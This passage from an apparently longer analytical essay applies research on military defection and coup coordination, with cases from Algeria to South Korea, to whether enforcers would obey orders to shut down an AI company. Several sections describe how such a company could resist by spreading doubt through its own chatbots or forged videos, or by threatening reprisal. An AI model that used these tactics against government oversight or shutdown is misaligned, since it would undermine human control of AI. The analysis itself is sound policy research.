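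Some rulers fill the army with members of their own ethnic or religious group. Such troops usually obey when the protesters come from another group, because they expect to lose a lot if the regime falls. Bahrain's Sunni army put down largely Shia protests in 2011 even though they were peaceful. In Syria, the core of the army, drawn from President Assad's Alawi minority, stayed loyal. Albrecht and Ohl think hierarchy explains more than sect in both countries. But the commanders in Bahrain included members of the ruling family, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

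Counterbalancing means dividing armed power among rival forces so that none can seize the state alone. It protects a ruler from coups but tends to leave the regular army neglected and resentful. Tunisia's army, which had long come second to the police, refused to save the president even though some protesters had attacked the police and the ruling party.

A third method is to buy the army's loyalty with money and political influence, as in Egypt and Algeria. Most of the benefits go to senior officers, so the generals have a reason to defend the regime, while the lower ranks may side with the people. These armies may suppress protests or hold back. Egypt's army held back in 2011 but killed large numbers of protesters in 2013.

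Splitting the security forces into specialised units can make them less likely to defect. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises work by the political scientist Christoph Dworschak, who distinguished counterbalancing, where forces are set up to check one another, from specialisation, where each force is trained and equipped for a particular task. In an average country, moving from minimal to moderate specialisation cut the likelihood of a defection in a given year of an uprising from 76% to 14%. He attributes this to specialised forces expecting to win and so seeing no reason to change sides. He counted only forces that openly joined the opposition, so these figures exclude forces that stood aside.

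Every army that refused in Pion-Berlin's cases thought the mission was not its job. A government choosing whom to send against an AI company should therefore look for people who already do similar work. An infantry battalion might feel misused, but US marshals already enforce court orders and some FBI agents already seize computers, so they would have little reason to feel that way.

Political loyalty is a more tempting criterion for choosing troops, but a riskier one. A president could pick troops from a friendly state's National Guard or a unit whose commander owes him a promotion. They would probably obey, but others would notice the choice, and officers who had been willing to help might conclude that the operation was partisan. Soldiers from a base near the company may have friends or spouses who work there. Soldiers from across the country are less likely to, but they would take longer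 to arrive.

Securing a data centre takes far fewer people than holding a capital, so a government could also try another unit if the first refused. If three units each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all three would refuse only one time in eight. Real units hear about each other's decisions, so the chance of all three refusing would be higher, and each attempt would take time.

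### Grewal's survey of Algerian soldiers

Most of this research reconstructs soldiers' reasons after the event. Grewal managed to ask soldiers while an uprising was going on.

In February 2019, Algerians began to protest every Friday against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who had been almost completely paralysed since a stroke. The army had killed hundreds of people during riots in 1988, and in 1992 it had cancelled an election that Islamists were winning, which led to a civil war that killed more than 200,000. This time it pushed Bouteflika out on 2 April. The protests carried on for almost another year, and the army never fired on the protesters, but it didn't join them. The generals ignored most of their demands, and the police arrested hundreds.

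Interviewing soldiers in person was too dangerous, so Grewal bought Facebook advertisements for an academic survey and ran them from April 2019 to February 2020. Of the 18,744 Algerians who completed it, 3,993 said they had served in the military. Grewal asked them whether a sergeant outranks a corporal and dropped everyone who got it wrong. He also dropped people who didn't give a rank and people whose answers contradicted each other, such as conscripts who claimed to be officers. Of the remaining 2,235, about a third were still serving. There were 680 soldiers, 1,073 non-commissioned officers, 412 junior officers and 70 senior officers.

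The main question was whether "the military" would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. Most respondents (73.5%) expected it to refuse, while 10.5% expected it to agree and 16% were neutral. In separate questions, 84% agreed that soldiers would not repress the protesters "because they are brothers", and 71% agreed that soldiers would not fire on their countrymen even if officers wanted to preserve the system.

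The 85% of respondents who saw the protests as entirely peaceful were about 10 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect restraint. Among senior officers the gap was about 35 points. Grewal explains this by arguing that violence gives generals an excuse for a crackdown they already want. Brookings' *Algeria's uprising*, an early report on the survey, also found senior officers less supportive of the protesters' demands than the lower ranks were. But the 35-point gap may rest on very few people. If senior officers saw violence at the same rate as other respondents, only about ten of the 70 surveyed did. Causation may also run the other way, since an officer who favours a crackdown has a motive to see violence.

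Respondents who now opposed the 1992 coup were about 5 points less supportive of repression, but only if they were old enough to remember the civil war. Grewal takes this as a sign that armies learn from their mistakes. Contrary to expectations, the 72 respondents with Western training were more supportive of repression than the rest.

### What the slogan did

Until August 2019 the survey also included a priming experiment, in which randomly chosen respondents read a short text before answering. Of the 1,659 people who took part, about 330 read nothing. Four other groups of roughly that size each read about one of the following:

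- the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers
- an opposition platform calling for "democratic control over the armed forces"
- Russia's concern about the protests, with a reminder that Russia is a major arms supplier to Algeria
- the United Nations' support for a peaceful transition

The chant raised expected restraint by about 10 points among conscripts and lowered it by about 8 among volunteers, so it had no effect on the sample as a whole. Grewal suggests that it reminded conscripts, whom the army drafts from the general population, how much they had in common with the protesters, and reminded volunteers how different they were. Nearly everyone had already heard the chant, so a single reminder was enough to produce these effects.

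The call for democratic control made officers expect less restraint but did not change what ordinary soldiers expected. Officers were the ones who stood to lose influence. The text about Russia lowered expected restraint by about 7 points, and the text about the United Nations had no effect.

The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the rest of the survey because respondents were randomly assigned what to read. But each group probably had only about 110 conscripts, judging by the make-up of the whole sample, so the true effect of the chant could be much smaller than 10 points, or larger.

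The sample doesn't represent the Algerian army, since it left out everyone without internet access and relied on people who chose to take part. Some respondents may never have served. More than a quarter of those who said they had failed the question about ranks, and 37% of civilians got it right, so an impostor could have passed by guessing. Grewal also asked what "the military" would do, because soldiers might not admit what they would do themselves. The 73.5% therefore measures expectations about other people, and someone who expects the army to refuse might still fire if his own officer told him to.

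The army held back, as most respondents had expected. But it never received an order to fire, so nobody knows whether the respondents were right about how it would have reacted to one.

### Why an AI company is an easier target than a crowd

Soldiers refuse orders because of the people they would have to hurt or because of the government giving the orders. Those people may be peaceful, relatives of the soldiers, or members of the public that the army believes it serves. The government may pay soldiers badly, misuse the army, break the law or act for selfish reasons. Most of the reasons concerning victims do not apply when the target is an AI company, but the complaints about the government still do.

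The largest difference between these uprisings and a move against an AI company is that the move may not require soldiers to hurt anyone. In each of the ten cases in *Staying Quartered*, soldiers who obeyed had to use force on people in the street. Guarding a data centre involves none of the harm to civilians that worried troops in the UMass survey.

Soldiers sent against an AI company may also face no crowd. Chenoweth told a Belfer Center interviewer that a movement's size matters because large numbers can provoke shifts in loyalty. A company with a few thousand employees is too small to stage a mass protest on its own, and the police could handle a picket by its employees without the army.

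Kinship would probably do little to make American soldiers refuse orders to move against an AI company. Algeria's conscripts came from the same families as the protesters, whereas the United States has had an all-volunteer force since 1973, and few of its soldiers have relatives at an AI laboratory. Grewal's result for volunteers suggests that an appeal to brotherhood from highly paid engineers might even backfire. The result comes from one survey in one country, but it gives a company no reason to expect such appeals to work.

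A company also could not easily claim to speak for the people. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. These results would give a soldier who puts the public's wishes above the president's little reason to protect a data centre. But the poll was about the pace of AI, and someone can want it to slow down without wanting troops to take over a company.

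Officers might have their own reasons to obey. In Algeria, they were more likely to expect repression after reading about a threat to the army's influence. A company that tried to dictate how the military may use its most important technology, or that seemed to be building a rival force, would threaten the military's influence much more directly than the Algerian opposition platform, which only 20% of the respondents had heard of. American officers accept civilian control, but by that they mean control by elected officials.

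All this makes obedience more likely than it was in Tunis or Cairo, and I would expect the same of most armies.

### What could still make soldiers hesitate

A shutdown could bring out the crowd of protesters that would otherwise be missing. If hospitals, employers and schools had come to depend on the company's models, switching them off would harm people who had no part in the dispute, and some of them would be angry with the government. A poll taken while the service is working is weak evidence of how they would feel a week after it stopped. Soldiers and their families use these products too, and some military users were already reluctant to give up Claude in 2026. A government could reduce this opposition by shutting down only the systems it considered dangerous, if its engineers could identify them.

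If employees or supporters blocked the gates, several of the reasons soldiers refuse orders in uprisings would then apply. Evidence from Algeria suggests that the protesters' best protection would be to stay peaceful.

If the company fought back with drones, soldiers would have few doubts that it was an enemy, and Stephan and Chenoweth expected armed opposition to unite troops. But Dahl and colleagues found more desertion in violent campaigns, and soldiers who thought the company was winning might desert. They would be leaving out of fear, so a better legal argument from the government would not bring them back.

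Grievances about pay, housing or repeated deployments would carry over unchanged to an operation against an AI company, since they have nothing to do with the target. The objection that this is not the army's job might carry over too, because American soldiers train to fight foreign enemies and many would see a raid on an American business as police work. They are more likely to accept the task as theirs if officials describe it as defending the country against an armed or hostile organisation. If officials describe it as enforcing a regulation, officers may reasonably think it should be left to the marshals.

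Other countries' armies would have a further reason to hesitate. In Algeria, expectations shifted with the position of the main arms supplier but not with that of the United Nations. Many governments buy their weapons from the United States and also host American companies' data centres. If one of them ordered its troops into such a site and the US government objected, its generals would have to consider whether they could still get spare parts for their weapons.

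Doubts about the government's motives may be the most serious obstacle. Armies that abandoned their presidents had often decided that the president no longer served the country. When people protest a stolen election, they argue this in public for weeks, and any soldier can understand them. The case against an AI company could be much harder to judge. It might rest on secret intelligence or on technical evidence that few people outside the industry could follow, and the company would deny it. In 2026 a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An officer who remembered that ruling would have good reason to ask whether the next emergency was real, and the government might be unable to show him the proof.

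## Why hesitation spreads from one person to the next

An officer who cannot judge the evidence against an AI company can still watch what other officers do. If they are moving, the operation will probably succeed and refusing would be dangerous. If they are waiting, he has a reason to wait too. Hume noticed that such guesses matter, but researchers of military coups have studied them most closely.

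### Singh's theory of coups

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who backs the losing side may face prison or a firing squad, and an army that splits evenly may start a civil war. Most officers therefore join whichever side they expect to win, even if they dislike it. If plotters convince enough officers that the coup has already succeeded, those officers fall in line and it does succeed, which Singh calls "making a fact".

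Singh rejected two older theories of coups. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* treats a coup as a small battle, which the faster and more skilful side should win. Singh replied that both sides hope to run the country afterwards, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually give up once the other side gains the advantage. Other writers treat a coup as an election among officers, in which the more popular cause wins. But *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with their choice. They talked about self-interest and their responsibility for their soldiers.

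Singh drew on 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He defines an attempt as an explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces to overthrow the government, and counts it as a success if it displaces the government for at least a week (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). About half of the attempts failed. Coups led by senior commanders succeeded more often than those led by middle-ranking officers or ordinary soldiers, which Singh attributes to generals' greater ability to make victory look certain. Coups also succeeded more often in countries where earlier coups had succeeded.

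These two correlations make up most of the statistical evidence, and each has another explanation. Sutton (2016) points out in a review, also titled *Seizing Power*, that generals may win because they command more firepower. The case studies are even narrower, with seven from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union. In one Ghanaian case, from 1967, the plotters controlled the news and persuaded senior officers not to resist, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reasonably counts that case against the theory.

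Orbach objects that officers' guesses about one another depend on beliefs they already share. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were thinking of joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Nobody of importance could support it after that, because everyone knew that everyone else regarded his word as final. In a democracy, a court ruling might have some of the same effect. An officer with no view of his own about an AI company may still expect his colleagues to follow the judge.

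### Moscow, August 1991

Singh's Soviet case is the most useful here because the coup failed even though its leaders had far more tanks than Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. On 19 August 1991 a group that included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB declared a state of emergency. They had already confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. They sent tanks into Moscow and took control of television, but failed to arrest Yeltsin, who reached the parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup.

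The plotters then made themselves look weak. At their press conference, the vice-president's hands shook. The main evening news, which they supposedly controlled, showed Yeltsin on his tank. A few tank crews went over to the parliament, and Yeltsin's side spread the word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. Orbach, summarising Singh, calls this a campaign of misinformation. It misled the plotters as well as the public. They had planned to storm the parliament on the second night, but they became almost certain that their troops would not obey and cancelled the attack at the last moment. The coup collapsed the next day.

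Nobody knows whether the troops would have obeyed. Many had good reason not to want to fire on a crowd of Muscovites, and that reluctance might have stopped the assault even if everyone had thought the coup was winning. The rumours and the reluctance probably reinforced each other, since a commander who dislikes an order will be quick to believe that other commanders are ignoring it.

Yeltsin's main advantage over an AI company was his elected office. He had won an election two months before the coup, and he issued decrees telling soldiers and officials on Russian territory to answer to him. An officer who abandoned the plotters could tell himself that he was obeying a different president. A chief executive would need a governor, a court or a faction in the cabinet to give officers an alternative authority to obey.

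### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish coup attempt of 15 July 2016 seems at first to contradict the theory. It began at about ten on a Friday evening, according to Esen and Gumuscu (2017). Soldiers took over TRT, the state broadcaster, and had a newsreader announce that the military was in charge, much as Singh would have advised, but the coup had failed by morning.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free, and he called his supporters into the streets over FaceTime while a journalist held her phone up to the camera on the news channel CNN Türk. The Express Tribune describes the call as a crucial turning point. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

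Singh thinks the plotters handled the media badly. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he pointed out that they left CNN Türk on the air until after Erdoğan's call and had a newsreader read their anonymous statement. A general who shows his face risks his life if the coup fails, so viewers infer that he expects to win. Singh contrasted this with Spain in 1981, where King Juan Carlos defeated a coup by opposing it on television in uniform, with all his medals.

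He thought it was too early to say whether social media could change the course of a coup. Twitter spreads information well, he said, but privately. A soldier who reads a post can't tell whether his colonel has read it too. A live broadcast creates common knowledge, since everyone watching knows that others are watching.

Orbach concludes instead that no single broadcast can decide a coup in a country with many channels, and that crowds matter more than Singh allowed. Esen and Gumuscu attribute much of the coup's failure to the ruling party's money, its hold on the media and its ability to mobilise people. RUSI, a British defence think tank, agreed with Singh that the plotters had no communications strategy, but warned that too little was known about the plot for a reliable assessment. Singh's theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any failed coup includes a clumsy announcement that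 can be blamed for the failure.

Both cases still support the weaker claim that officers' beliefs about other people's intentions affected what they did, and that anyone who wanted to change those beliefs had to do it in public. Controlling broadcasting now helps both governments and plotters less than it once did.

### When it pays to obey

A little algebra shows how confident someone must be before obeying. Suppose that an enforcer thinks only about his own interests and that the operation succeeds with probability p. He can end up in four positions:

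| | Operation succeeds | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|
| He obeys | gains b | loses c |
| He refuses | loses d | 0 |

Here b might be a commendation, c whatever the winning side does to people who acted against it, and d a court-martial. On average, obeying is worth pb − (1 − p)c and refusing is worth −pd. He obeys if the first is at least as large as the second:

pb − (1 − p)c ≥ −pd

Moving the terms around gives p(b + c + d) ≥ c, or

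p ≥ c / (b + c + d)

With b = 1, c = 5 and d = 4, he needs to think the operation has at least a 50% chance of success. If c falls to 1, about 17% is enough. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, use a cutoff of the same form for a regime's supporters deciding whether to stand by it or desert.

The rule is more realistic if he can also object to the order itself. If obeying would bring him guilt or danger of size m whoever wins, the chance of success he needs before he obeys rises to (c + m) / (b + c + d). With b = 1, c = 1 and d = 4, an m of 2 raises this threshold from 17% to 50%, and if m is above 5 he refuses even when he is certain the operation will succeed. The value of m can be higher for a soldier told to fire on a crowd than for one told to guard a gate, a difference that Singh's theory mostly leaves out.

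The other change is to let him shirk, which brings suspicion that lowers his payoff by 0.5 whichever side wins. With b = 1, c = 5, d = 4 and no moral objection, he now refuses openly only if p is below 12.5%, obeys fully only if it is above 75%, and shirks in between. Fear of the company's revenge would therefore show up mostly as engine trouble and requests for clarification, which the government could easily mistake for ordinary confusion.

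### What failure would cost when the target is an AI company

The people carrying out an operation against one of today's companies would lose little if it failed. If FBI agents failed to shut down a data centre, they would go home, and the company would sue the government. Agents who acted in good faith under a warrant would seldom have to pay anything themselves.

The loss would be much larger if the company might end up running the country, because it could then punish the people who had moved against it. It might identify them from cameras, phone records and its own products. The more dangerous a company becomes, the more urgently the government needs people to act against it, and the more each of them has to lose by doing so. Acting early is safer partly because c is still low.

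Law can raise or lower c. The prospect of a later trial raises it, as it may have done for Bolivia's generals after 2003. A warrant, a written legal opinion and a promise to pay legal costs all lower it. Keeping the participants' names secret would also lower it, but might make the operation look less legitimate. A company could also reward people who refused. A reward given only if the operation failed would have the same effect as an equal increase in c. A well-paid job after the army might be enough for some.

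The penalty for refusing matters just as much, and it varies widely between enforcers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Person and order | b | c | d | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier told to secure the site of a weak company | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17% |
| Soldier told to secure the site of a company that may take power | 1 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| Cloud engineer asked to suspend the company's account | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
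| Company employee told to resist the government | 1 | 5 | 1 | 71% |

The cloud engineer has little to fear from the company, but nobody can court-martial him either, so he needs as much confidence as the soldier facing a dangerous opponent. A court order would change that by adding a penalty for contempt. In the last row, success means the company holds out. Its employees risk prison if it does not, while the company can normally do no worse than dismiss those who walk out. On these numbers, a chief executive who depends on human staff has a harder coordination problem than the president.

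### How one refusal can become a hundred

The outcome depends on more than the confidence people need, because p itself depends on how many others obey. In a 1978 article, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how sensitive the result can be. He used a riot as his example, but the same reasoning applies equally well to refusal.

In a hypothetical group of 100 soldiers outside a data centre, each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before he does. One soldier's threshold is 0, another's is 1, another's is 2, and so on up to 99. The soldier at 0 refuses on his own. The soldier at 1 has now seen one refusal, so he refuses too, which is enough for the soldier at 2. This continues until all 100 have refused.

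If the soldier whose threshold was 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the soldier at 0 would still refuse, but nobody would join after seeing only one refusal, so no one else would refuse. The average thresholds of the two units differ by only one hundredth of a point, but an observer who saw a mutiny in one and a lone objector in the other would probably conclude that the units held very different opinions.

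A large change in opinion can also have no effect on behavior. If 90 soldiers have thresholds of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 99, nobody refuses, because each is waiting for at least 10 others to refuse first. A propaganda campaign that lowers every threshold by 9 would be a great success by the standards of persuasion research, but the lowest threshold would then be 1 and still nobody would refuse. If the campaign lowers every threshold by 10, one soldier refuses without waiting for anyone, and the other 89 follow in turn. A survey of the average soldier's attitude would detect the drop of 9 but would not show whether it changed how many soldiers would refuse.

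Real units are less finely balanced than this. Soldiers can't count refusals across a whole battalion, and their thresholds shift with fatigue, rumour and the look on their sergeant's face. Refusal that has stopped spreading might start again by chance. Officers can also interrupt the spread by removing the first soldier to refuse before others see him, or by sending in a unit that hasn't heard about him.

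Something like this happened in Tunisia in January 2011. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) describes how the sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin used interviews and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation to reconstruct, hour by hour, the day the president fled. The commander of an elite unit guarding the Interior Ministry sent messages, some cryptic and some false, to the heads of similar units. They followed his lead one after another until the president lost his protection and fled. Gallopin thinks old grievances are not the main explanation. This seems to conflict with *Staying Quartered*, which found grievances in most of the armies that refused orders, including Tunisia's. They could both be right if grievances lower everyone's threshold for refusing but someone still has to refuse first.

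A government can recover even if its first troops hesitate. During the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the first Chinese troops sent into Beijing were confused, and many shirked or disobeyed. Deng Xiaoping withdrew them, then brought in soldiers from remote regions after intense indoctrination, so that everyone expected the crackdown to go through. This took about two weeks, and a government facing a fast-moving company might not have that long.

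### When everyone knows something slightly different

In Granovetter's model, people react to what they have seen others do, but in many operations they must decide before they can see what others are doing. If everyone knew exactly how many people the operation needed, and knew that everyone else knew it too, we could not predict from theory what would happen. Everyone might obey because they expected the others to obey, or hold back because they expected the others to hold back.

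The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way around this in 1993, with what they called global games. These are coordination games in which each person has slightly different private information. Suppose that an operation needs a share s of the people who receive the order, and that each of them has his own rough estimate of s. Someone who is exactly undecided has no idea whether his colleagues' estimates are higher or lower than his. Any turnout from nobody to everybody looks equally likely to him, so he puts the chance of reaching s at 1 − s. He obeys if that is at least c / (b + c + d). When the private estimates are very accurate, the operation therefore goes ahead if

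s ≤ (b + d) / (b + c + d)

An operation can therefore rely on up to 83% of the people ordered to take part if the soldier needs 17% confidence, but only half if the soldier needs 50%. A small change can still cause a sudden, large shift in behavior, as in Granovetter's example, but now anyone who knew the payoffs could work out where that shift would happen.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a coordination model to coups from 1950 to 2021. Its data include 839 country-years with at least one coup attempt, 376 of which saw a success. It assumes high participation in coups that the records describe as popular and low participation in those described as conspiratorial. Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while all 198 conspiratorial ones failed. A coordination theory would predict this pattern, but whoever compiled the records knew how each coup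 had ended, which may have influenced the descriptions.

They then asked what would have happened if the participants had been better informed. The number of successful coups hardly changed. The rate of coordination errors, such as a coup that attracts wide support and fails anyway, fell by about half, but that means only a drop from three cases to about one among 398 coups. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory experiments give the theory only limited support. People often seem to reason one or two steps ahead instead of working out the full equilibrium, so the exact position of the cliff edge deserves little trust.

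### Manipulated information

Someone who cannot change the facts might still change what people believe about them. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2013) models a regime that its citizens can overthrow if enough of them act. The regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger than it is. The citizens know it exaggerates but not by how much, because regimes of different strength exaggerate by different amounts.

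Edmond found that more information can help the regime. When people receive many reports, their estimates of the regime's strength are close together, so the regime can deter most of them at once by raising the average estimate slightly. More reliable information, from media less willing to repeat the regime's message, hurts the regime, and a given percentage increase in reliability matters exactly twice as much as the same increase in quantity. He thought this was why radio and mass newspapers had helped early twentieth-century dictatorships, and that social media might hurt their successors.

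In an operation against an AI company, the company takes the place of the regime in Edmond's model, which falls if enough people act together. The company would want the enforcers to think it was too strong to stop. The model suggests that it would have the best chance of convincing them if they learned about the crisis from many sources it could influence, such as its own chatbots. A few sources beyond its reach, perhaps a military radio network or a known commander's voice, would protect them more than a large amount of extra news.

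Governments can use propaganda too. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2026) modeled propaganda from both sides and found that a regime close to collapse does best to stay quiet while its opponents keep spreading theirs. But they assume that people take messages at face value. Soldiers who had been warned about AI-generated fakes might disbelieve everything, including genuine orders.

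Tyson and Smith add a reason why secret briefings might not be enough. In their model, well-informed people respond to public news as strongly as badly informed people do, because the two groups need to act together. A general who has seen the classified evidence may know that a televised claim is false and still hesitate, because his troops have seen only the broadcast.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), the recent paper most directly about coups, focuses on fear instead of manipulated information. It models coups among a small elite in which the losers face a purge. Because waiting offers no protection, people who might have stayed neutral rush to pick a side. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters up to a point, beyond which nobody wants to join them. Threats from a company might similarly frighten a few officials into standing aside while convincing the rest that they had to stop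 it.

Capozza also argues that influence in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, so adding more people achieves nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the success of popular coups in Baker and colleagues' data, but it seems right for a data centre, where one captain at the gate matters more than a thousand sympathetic soldiers in another state.

### How far a raid resembles a coup

A soldier ordered to raid a company normally receives only one command, whereas a coup forces officers to choose between rival ones. His superiors all want the same thing, he has been trained to obey, and he has no reason to think that his colleagues are considering anything else. He therefore starts out almost certain that they will obey. Even if he needs to be at least 50% confident of that before he obeys himself, a rumour would have to lower his confidence a long way to make him hold back.

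If somebody with a plausible claim to authority contradicts the order, enforcers have to guess which command the others will follow. A judge might forbid the operation while the president insists on it, or a governor might tell the National Guard to stay where it is. Many enforcers might then follow neither command, as Russian units did when the Wagner mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023. A forged video of a general could create the same doubt for an hour or two. A company that wanted to stop a raid would gain more from using its persuasive powers to create such doubt than from trying to win soldiers over to its cause.

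The small size of a raid usually helps the government because it needs only a small share of the available people. If it needs ten agents and has a hundred to choose from, s is only 10%, and the formula puts the operation far from the cliff edge. But some small tasks need everyone who can do them. If only five engineers can shut down a system safely and all five must take part, s is 100%, and one doubtful engineer can stop the operation. Training more people to do such jobs would be a cheap precaution.

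The mathematics also applies less well to small groups. Global games usually assume that many people decide at the same time and that no one person can change the outcome. In a raid, people mostly decide one after another while a superior watches, and a single lawyer or engineer can determine the outcome. Granovetter's model fits better because everyone looks at whoever went first, so the choice of the first unit matters more than the opinion of the average one.

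Publicity can spread hesitation before a raid and limit it once the raid has begun. A government that threatens a raid for weeks gives its own people time to discover one another's doubts, while acting without warning leaves little time for hesitation to spread. Once the operation has begun, though, official silence lets rumours spread, as the plotters in Moscow found. A named official who appeared on television with a court order would show who was acting and on what legal authority, which the Turkish plotters' newsreader could not. Plotters can learn from the same cases, so an official acting without lawful authority would try to look just as certain.

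## Recent cases in which enforcers stood aside

In June 2023, Russian ground forces let a private army drive most of the way to Moscow. In December 2024, South Korean soldiers did as little as they could to help their president shut down parliament, and six weeks later his bodyguards stepped out of the way of the police. South Korean courts have since examined both Korean events in detail, but much of what outsiders know about the Russian one still comes from official statements, videos and anonymous briefings.

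### The Wagner mutiny, 23–24 June 2023

The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin ran Wagner, a private military company funded by the Russian state. President Vladimir Putin later said the state had spent just over 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, on Wagner in the year to May 2023. Wagner's men had done much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, and Prigozhin blamed their losses on the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. On 10 June Shoigu ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with his ministry by 1 July. That would have ended Wagner's independence, and Prigozhin refused.

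At about nine in the evening on Friday 23 June, Prigozhin accused the army of firing missiles at his camps, which the ministry denied. He announced a march to remove the ministry's leaders and insisted it was not a coup. The security service, the FSB, opened a criminal case and urged Wagner's men to disobey Prigozhin and detain him. General Sergei Surovikin, who commanded the air force and was friendly with Wagner, recorded a video asking the fighters to turn back.

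Wagner's columns crossed from occupied Ukraine into Russia overnight. By half past seven on Saturday morning, Prigozhin was posting videos from the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, a command centre for the war, which he said his men had taken without firing a shot. A deputy defence minister and Vladimir Alekseyev, a senior military intelligence officer, met him there. Alekseyev had recorded an appeal against the mutiny a few hours earlier. When Prigozhin said he wanted Shoigu and Gerasimov, Alekseyev laughed and told him to take them.

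At ten o'clock Putin went on television. He called the mutiny treason and said the armed forces had received the necessary orders, but he did not name Prigozhin. By then another column was heading north on the motorway to Moscow, which is about 1,000 kilometres from Rostov.

The resistance came mainly from the air. Helicopters attacked the column, and Wagner shot down a command plane and between one and six helicopters. Estimates of the death toll range from 13 to 29, mostly airmen. On the ground, officials parked lorries across the motorway and had excavators dig it up. Police and National Guard units took up positions on the southern edge of Moscow, and Chechen forces set out for Rostov but did not fight. A few soldiers joined Wagner, but no large unit is known to have done so.

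At about 8:30 that evening Prigozhin said that his men had come within 200 kilometres of Moscow and would turn back to avoid bloodshed. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had brokered a deal under which Russia would drop the charges and Prigozhin would move to Belarus. He left Rostov at about eleven, while a crowd cheered. On 23 August he and Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's military commander, died in a plane crash.

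### Why so few Russian units fought

The simplest explanation is that few troops were in Wagner's way. Most of the combat-ready army was in Ukraine, and the head of the National Guard, Viktor Zolotov, said he had concentrated his forces around Moscow. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men. Western estimates were nearer 8,000, still far more than a regional police force could stop. The shortage of troops is a better explanation for Wagner's advance toward Moscow than for what happened in Rostov, where its men walked into the headquarters of an army at war.

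Commanders may also have had no clear orders. European security officials later told reporters that the Kremlin gave regional commanders little direction for most of the day. Putin said that from the start he had ordered his forces to avoid serious bloodshed. A colonel would have stayed in barracks whether he had received no orders or an order to avoid bloodshed, so we cannot tell from the soldiers' behaviour which account is true.

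Some officers sympathised with Prigozhin. Many of them shared his low opinion of Shoigu and Gerasimov, and he was careful to attack those two men and not the president. Investigators reportedly questioned several senior officers afterwards, and Surovikin lost his command in August. But if sympathy were the only reason forces stood aside, more people would have joined Wagner.

Hardly any ground units fought for either side, as Singh's theory would predict if officers were waiting to see who would win. The column's experienced soldiers and air defences made it dangerous to attack, and officers who joined it would be traitors if the mutiny failed. A deal was also possible throughout because Prigozhin still professed loyalty to Putin, so an officer who killed Wagner's men on Saturday morning might have learned that night that Putin had forgiven them. This is roughly what happened to the pilots'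 commanders. The evidence fits a mixture of poor orders and waiting, but nobody outside the Russian command can say how much each contributed.

### South Korea's martial law, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late one evening. He accused the opposition, which had a majority in the National Assembly, of plotting against the state, and the decree that followed banned all political activity. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so the troops had to prevent 151 of the 300 members from gathering and voting to end it.

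| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law. |
| 10:49 to 11:31 pm | The officer controlling the airspace over central Seoul keeps special forces helicopters waiting. |
| About 11:50 pm | The first helicopters land at the Assembly. Police are already blocking its gates. |
| About 12:30 am | Yoon phones the special forces commander and tells him to break down the doors and drag people out. Soldiers smash windows and climb in. |
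| About 1:00 am | All 190 members who have reached the chamber vote to end martial law. |
| 1:06 am | Soldiers cut the power to part of the building for about five minutes. |
| About 4:30 am | The cabinet lifts martial law. |

Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command kept the helicopters out of restricted airspace for 42 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. His job required him to ask, and he did not defy anyone. He let them in only when army headquarters approved the flight. This delay may have mattered most, because without it the soldiers would probably have reached the chamber before most of the lawmakers did.

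The order to drag people out failed further down the chain of command. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who took Yoon's call, had sent his soldiers to the Assembly as instructed. He later said that he recognised this further order as illegal and did not carry it out, although some version of it reached his subordinates. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces officer at the scene, told a court that his brigade commander had ordered him to pull lawmakers out and that he never passed the order on to his men. Yoon denied giving any such order, but the Constitutional Court found that he had.

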